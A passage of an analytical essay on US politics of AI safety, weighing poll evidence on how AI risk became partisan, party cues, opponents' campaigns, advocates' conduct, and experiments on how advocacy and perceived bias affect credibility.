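Two careful readers could apply all six checks and reach different answers. Someone who thinks computing power limits AI progress will see how the data centre freeze could work, while someone who expects engineers to find ways round a shortage will not. The reader's politics can also affect these judgements, although giving a reason for each clause makes that easier for others to spot.

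The checks cover only a law's text, so they can't show whether an agency will enforce it. A good result also doesn't mean that a policy is wise. SB 53 does better than the other proposals partly because it requires so little. A law that required developers to publish a one-page summary of their plans each year might do even better and achieve almost nothing.

When a bill needs a coalition, legislators deliberately add clauses with other aims in exchange for votes. Suppose a safety rule would bring $10 billion in benefits but has only a 20% chance of passing. Adding a clause on union jobs would cost $1 billion and raise the chance to 60%. The expected benefit would rise from $2 billion to $5.4 billion, even though the clause does nothing for safety. Removing the clause would probably mean losing the safety rule too. Voters can judge this bargain if the sponsors admit what they traded, unlike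 a clause slipped in unnoticed.

A proposal that fails most of the checks may reduce the risk more than one that passes them. If progress in AI depends on ever larger data centres, the Sanders freeze, even with its conditions about wages and electricity bills, would slow the most dangerous systems far more than SB 53 can.

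## Has AI risk become a partisan issue, and did advocates make it one?

Republican voters used to worry more about AI than Democratic voters, but this has reversed since 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans each year whether AI's growing role in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In June 2026, Democrats were for the first time more likely than Republicans to say they were more concerned.

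| Year | Republicans more concerned than excited | Democrats more concerned than excited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans +13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats +7 |

After 2023, concern fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats, so the change in either party explains only half of the reversal. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern did not change significantly in the rest of each party.

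Pew's question is so broad that someone who dislikes chatbots in schools can give the same answer as someone who fears extinction. Worry about jobs may explain much of the change among Democrats. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the share of Republicans went from 70% to 68%.

### What the parties' voters disagree about

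Polls from the autumn of 2026 that asked more specific questions also found Democrats more worried. YouGov asked how serious AI's risks are in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers an AP-NORC poll about the speed of development. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll about particular dangers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters in Georgia. The last row of the table comes from a University of Maryland survey about specific rules.

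| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | Los Angeles Times |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 36% | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions | 68% | 55% | The Pulse of NH |
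| The government should do more to regulate AI | 82% | 61% | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Companies should tell the government, if asked, how they trained AI that makes decisions | 76% | 77% | University of Maryland |

The gap is widest on inequality, which divided the parties long before AI did. It disappears on the rule about training, perhaps because that question described a narrow duty and respondents weighed arguments for and against it. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 Americans, including most people in both parties, said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters think their own party would handle it better.

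The parties also disagree about how much to give up for safety. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether to slow AI development if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep America's lead over China.

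Wording affects these poll answers. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, though Republicans were more opposed. Change Research mostly polls for progressive clients, but the conservative Institute for Family Studies got a similar result from Republicans. Its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that Trump voters in Republican states were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm.

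A year earlier the parties had looked closer together. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a 2025 poll in which 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI would threaten the future of humanity. Majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation, and party made no significant difference to support for it after the researchers adjusted for age, income, ideology and other characteristics. But ideology overlaps so much with party that adjusting for it can hide party's effect. The gap between the parties on extinction risk was 7 points in that poll and 16 in the October 2026 poll, but the questions differed, so the gap may not have widened that much.

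Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that left-wing and right-wing people supported AI regulation about equally. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents also chose between pairs of invented proposals, which differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. They chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. People on the left were no keener on government rules than people on the right, contrary to what Lundgren and Tallberg had expected.

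These results are compatible with a partisan divide in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about income equality, public ownership and government responsibility, and didn't use party membership. Only 2,012 of the respondents were American, and the main results pool all seven countries. They also compared support for regulation between people who saw AI as equally risky. If Republicans oppose regulation because their party has persuaded them that AI is safe, that method would hide the party's influence.

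The parties' voters now differ in how worried they are, but most Republicans still want more regulation. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research in which voters were already dividing by party over how to respond to AI's effect on jobs. They could also divide by party over catastrophic risk.

### Party cues

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which voters use to form their own views. In an experiment published in 2019, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. On average, the Republicans moved towards the position they were told he held.

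Cues can also push opponents away. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes an experiment that Politico ran with Public First, a polling company unrelated to the super PAC network. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill he endorsed, while his opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist him. People have been arguing about taxes for much longer than about AI, so a cue could move opinions on AI even further.

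In 2024 Trump called AI "scary" and "dangerous", according to a comment under the LessWrong essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*. But by September 2026 he was calling warnings about AI a hoax and saying that it needed no "guardrails" except a strong and smart president, according to Mother Jones.

The hoax posts came about three months after Pew's latest survey, so they cannot have caused the reversal in its figures, but an earlier cue could have. The gap between the parties moved by 20 points between the summers of 2023 and 2026, and half of that movement came between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. In those months Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and the heads of several large technology companies attended his inauguration. Republicans could now see AI as their president's project, and Democrats as that of his wealthy allies. This would explain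 why the parties moved in opposite directions and why the most ideological voters moved furthest. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* adds that in 2025 the parties were equally worried about AI but still differed in how far they trusted the United States to regulate it.

Party cues have had limits so far. In Georgia, 61% of Republicans wanted more government regulation in October, a month after Trump's hoax posts. Trump had also sent a mixed signal in late September by signing a voluntary safety accord with AI companies. A single poll can't show whether the Republican figure would have been higher without his posts.

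### Dislike of the remedy

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay coined the term "solution aversion" for the tendency to deny a problem because one dislikes the proposed solution. In an experiment they published in 2014, participants read a scientific forecast of global warming and a policy for dealing with it. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the policy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and 55% did when it was free-market innovation in green technology. Democrats accepted the forecast equally often in both cases. But in another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

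AI safety advocates mostly ask for regulation, and some Republicans may doubt the danger because they oppose that remedy. This would fit YouGov's finding that only 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious. It fits the Politico poll less well, because people who accept that AI might destroy humanity but still oppose slowing down are not denying the problem. They may think that slowing down would mean giving up too much.

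Solution aversion also doesn't fit the timing well. Republicans disliked regulation just as much in 2023, when they were more worried about AI than Democrats were. They may not yet have connected that worry with regulation, since Congress was only beginning to discuss AI laws. But solution aversion still can't easily explain why Democrats became more worried, unless they had earlier been unusually relaxed about AI because they had not thought about regulating it.

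An experiment like Campbell and Kay's would test the idea better than a poll. Researchers could give everyone the same evidence about loss of control, then describe a different remedy to each group, such as a federal licence, liability in court, or limits on selling chips to China. If Republicans rated the danger higher when the remedy was limiting chip sales, solution aversion would be part of the explanation. Advocates would then have a reason to offer more than one remedy, provided each one reduced the risk.

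### The opponents' campaigns

Opponents of regulation have tried hard to make AI safety look left-wing. The super PAC network Leading the Future began in August 2025, and David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering that October. In September 2026, a memo against effective altruists circulated in the White House. Mother Jones reports that the New York Post then described effective altruists as a "group of woke elitists". The activist Chris Rufo joked that no regulatory body with a "they/them" on it would make good decisions.

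These campaigns came after Pew's survey in the summer of 2025, by which time 14 points of the 20-point shift had already happened, so they can explain at most the last 6. They may matter more from now on, since a voter who had never heard of effective altruism in 2025 has probably heard something negative about it since.

Campaigns can also influence politicians before they influence voters. If a donor persuades a senator to oppose AI regulation and the senator's supporters follow him, a pollster will see voters taking a cue from their party, although the donor started it. Campaign influence and party cues therefore overlap, and annual polls can't separate them.

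### The advocates' own part

The charge against advocates goes back to the Biden administration. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In December, Politico reported that staff at RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had played a key role in drafting it. In July 2024, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal the order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas".

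So before Sacks or Leading the Future began their campaigns, Republican leaders were already attacking a measure that safety advocates had helped write. An executive order comes from one party's president, and the next president can revoke it in a day. Advocates could have insisted on bills with sponsors from both parties. They had reason not to wait, since Congress was unlikely to pass anything soon and some of them thought time was short. But the reporting rule did not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, so they accepted political harm for a fairly small gain in safety.

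The order also dealt with discrimination, and Republicans who disliked that part had some reason to call it left-wing. It is harder to show that the advocates changed voters' minds. Between 2023 and 2024, while Biden was still in office, Republicans' concern fell by 4 points and Democrats' did not change. Few voters would have known who drafted the order, and a Republican who disliked Biden would probably have opposed it regardless. The episode also did not turn Republican politicians against all AI regulation, since nearly every Republican senator voted in 2025 to remove the ban on state AI laws.

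A former Biden official quoted in Transformer said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists (EAs) as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", a senator known for attacking big companies, while the left in Washington thinks "EAs are the devil". If the official is right, the movement was never universally seen as a branch of the Democratic Party, even by Democrats.

### What the timing can show

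Poll dates can rule out a cause that came too late, but they can't show which of several earlier causes mattered. Trump's return, technology companies' friendliness towards him and the revocation of Biden's order all fell between the same two surveys. So did a year of improvements in AI, which might have worried Democrats in white-collar jobs whatever politicians said.

People changing parties can't explain much of the drop in worry among Republicans. If worried Republicans had left the party, the share who were worried would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. But for departures alone to lower that share from 59% to 49%, about a fifth of all Republicans would have had to leave, and every one of them would have had to be worried about AI.

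On this evidence, the main cause was most likely the change of president and the cues that came with it, because they fit the dates and explain why both parties moved. Opponents' campaigns came too late to start the reversal. Advocates probably gave Republican leaders an early reason for suspicion, but no poll shows that this suspicion spread to voters.

A randomised experiment could improve on this guesswork, and *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* is the registered plan for one that was due to finish on 1 November 2026. Some participants are first asked to think about their economic identity, and then all participants divide $100 among organisations that deal with different effects of AI. The results could show whether the identity people have in mind changes which effects they care about, but the experiment covers only economic and social effects, not extinction.

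### The comparison with climate change

Trump has compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* uses the same comparison to caution AI safety advocates. It argues that climate change became partisan even though campaigners had a universal message and "polar bears". In its account, industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes spent decades and billions of dollars making the issue look left-wing, and activists helped them by taking positions on every other fashionable cause. Republicans who might have listened decided that climate policy was part of a package they disliked.

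The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed decades of American news coverage of climate change for papers published in 2018 and 2021. They found that politicians appeared in the coverage much more than organised climate sceptics did. Democrats' messages were also more frequent and more consistent than Republicans', which were often ambiguous in the early years. Republican voters tended to become more sceptical after coverage of Democratic politicians who supported climate action. Merkley and Stecula concluded that many Republicans were reacting against Democrats as well as following their own leaders.

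If they are right, an activist's opinions about housing or the Middle East probably mattered less than which politicians appeared on the news to talk about the climate. For AI, the choice of public champions would then matter more than researchers' behaviour on social media. Someone who hears about extinction risk only from Bernie Sanders may start to treat it as a Democratic belief, even if all safety researchers keep quiet about politics. Republican champions such as Josh Hawley may make that less likely.

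Climate action needed support from politicians, and Democrats did nothing wrong by giving it. Merkley and Stecula also ran a survey experiment, but their finding that scepticism followed the coverage is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because other things may have changed over the same period. Climate change was an expensive problem for oil-producing states, most of them Republican, and that expense might have divided the parties even without news coverage.

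The essay treats the split as the likely result of any campaign for regulation and international agreements. A commenter calls this too simple and points out that almost half of the potential voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action. The commenter expects AI safety to divide nationalists from internationalists instead. American opinion on China already partly supports that prediction.

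### Should advocates stay silent about other politics?

The essay argues that safety advocates who comment on immigration, feminism or campus culture damage the credibility of the whole movement. It compares them to a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress and raises money, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform, and people start to wonder whether the asteroid is real.

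It does not want advocates to avoid politics altogether, since rules on computing power and treaties with rival countries are political. It distinguishes these from "hobby politics", by which it means everything the mission doesn't require, and proposes three rules:

- Safety organisations should take no position on other issues and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety.
- The more public an advocate's role is, the more she should keep her other causes to herself.
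- Advocates should deliberately seek champions on both the left and the right.

The story of the astronomer combines two complaints. One is that her other interests show she doesn't really believe in the asteroid. Those interests are weak evidence of that, because people with a serious illness still have opinions about housing, and a sincerely frightened astronomer would too. The other is that she annoys people whose help she needs, which could be true however sincere she is.

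A commenter offers Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, as a counterexample. Stallman posts about dozens of causes and writes about the climate almost every day, yet the commenter has never doubted that he takes the issue seriously. The essay's author replies that Stallman repeatedly damaged his own causes by communicating badly, and mentions his resignation as president of the Free Software Foundation. Both could be right, since Stallman convinced people he was sincere and still lost influence.

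Another commenter thinks advocates should have joined the left long ago. The commenter argues that people who feared AI but didn't share the left's suspicion of business went to work for the AI companies and helped them race. The author replies that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, which is the opposite of thinking it might take over. An alliance with one side would also leave advocates without access whenever the other side was in power. Distrust of companies can help advocates notice risks, but it doesn't require joining a party.

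Others want a coalition broader than the left. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes that advocates go to town halls, unions and churches and find common ground over the concentration of power. It also suggests working with No Kings, a protest movement against Trump. Churches and unions include many Republicans, but a joint campaign with No Kings would lead most of Trump's voters to conclude that AI safety was not for them.

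A broad coalition doesn't have to sound partisan. Engagious, a consultancy, tested messages on groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Its *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules worked with all of them. The story covered present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then the Hugging Face break-in, and only then catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would agree, but the result suggests that advocates can talk about harms other than catastrophe without taking a side.

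Leicht warns in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would summon "spirits it cannot control". The Center for AI Safety faced a small version of this problem when it hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to speak to the public. Transformer reports that it parted with him about two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. He still argues that advocates should seek out people who are worried about their children or a local data centre, because the movement was getting nowhere without them.

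To stick to a single issue, advocates also have to agree on what the issue is. One commenter says that many people in AI safety see these other causes as the same problem, or as having the same root. Someone who expects catastrophe to begin with a dictator using obedient machines will see surveillance law as part of AI safety, while people who fear only an escaped model will consider it an unrelated political interest. Organisations can't settle that disagreement with the essay's rules, so they would have to state what they think causes catastrophe before deciding which subjects to avoid.

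The remaining option is to accept partisanship. A party that adopts a cause gives it campaigners, money and votes, while a cause with broad but mild support may never become a priority. The Affordable Care Act became law in 2010 with no Republican votes and survived the attempt to repeal it in 2017. But Democrats also passed a large climate law alone in 2022, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of its tax credits ahead of schedule.

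In the next Congress, an AI bill will still need the votes of at least four Republican senators and could face Trump's veto, which counts against making AI risk a partisan issue. Partisanship might help more in states that one party controls, such as California, but a state law is less useful against catastrophe if a federal law can override it.

### What advocacy does to credibility

Three experiments test parts of the essay's advice. The first suggests that scientists can recommend policies without losing much trust. John Kotcher and four colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a biography of an invented climate scientist and one of his Facebook posts. Different versions of the post only reported a finding, discussed the merits of different policies, or urged action. Two versions recommended a particular policy, either limiting carbon emissions from coal power stations or building more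 nuclear ones. Participants found the scientist about equally credible in every version except the one recommending nuclear power, where they found him less credible.

A safety researcher who calls for audits is therefore probably not ruining her reputation, though the nuclear result suggests that this depends on the policy. The experiment tested a single post by a stranger, so it can't show what happens when a well-known researcher campaigns for years. The post was also about the invented scientist's own field, so the experiment doesn't cover cases like the astronomer's posts about zoning.

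Endorsing a candidate seems to damage trust more. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In an experiment with 4,260 participants the following year, Floyd Zhang told some of them about the endorsement and gave the others unrelated information about the journal. He reported in 2023 that Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted Nature much less. They were also less likely to ask for its articles about Covid-19 vaccines when he offered them, and their trust in scientists in general fell slightly. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

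This result casts doubt on the essay's exception for endorsements over AI safety. Much of Nature's case for endorsing Biden concerned Trump's treatment of science and the pandemic, which were close to its own work, and the journal still lost trust. A safety organisation that endorsed a candidate because of his AI policy might lose trust in the same way. The advocates' super PACs have tried to limit this loss of trust by backing candidates from both parties.

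In the third experiment, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot tried to persuade each person of the view that most economists hold. Beforehand, some participants read that developers had trained it on material slanted towards the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans and Trump for Democrats.

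Without a warning, participants' agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced the persuasion by 28% (plausible range 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their opinion dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. Those who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, as people often do when they think an opponent is lecturing them.

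ChatGPT isn't a safety advocate, and people may react differently to a human or to a subject on which they have no fixed opinion. But in the experiment, the same chatbot looked hostile to Democrats or to Republicans depending on which warning people read, even though it had done nothing partisan in the conversation. An opponent could likewise make an advocate who had kept quiet about politics look partisan, a risk that the essay underestimates. No rule about hobby politics would have prevented the New York Post's attack on Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book on extinction risk. The Post ran a story about his private life that barely discussed his work, according to Mother Jones.

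Even so, the warning left nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect intact. An advocate accused this way can still change minds by giving reasons, and she has more to gain from answering the argument than from protesting the attack.

The experiments also give a rough idea of how much support an advocate might lose by taking sides. Suppose her partisanship has the same effect on Republicans as the strongest warning had on participants. About 12 fewer of every 100 Republicans she talks to would change their minds completely. To make up for that, she would have to win over 12 more of every 100 Democrats because they like her politics. Zhang's results suggest that she wouldn't, since the endorsement did so little to raise Biden supporters' trust.

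The evidence is therefore strongest for the essay's rule against endorsements and weakest for its rule about personal opinions, which none of the three experiments tested. The evidence also doesn't justify advocates hiding their politics. Federal records list political donations, and many advocates have years of posts online. Opponents can use these to expose an advocate who claims to have no politics, but not one who admits how she votes and keeps it out of her testimony.
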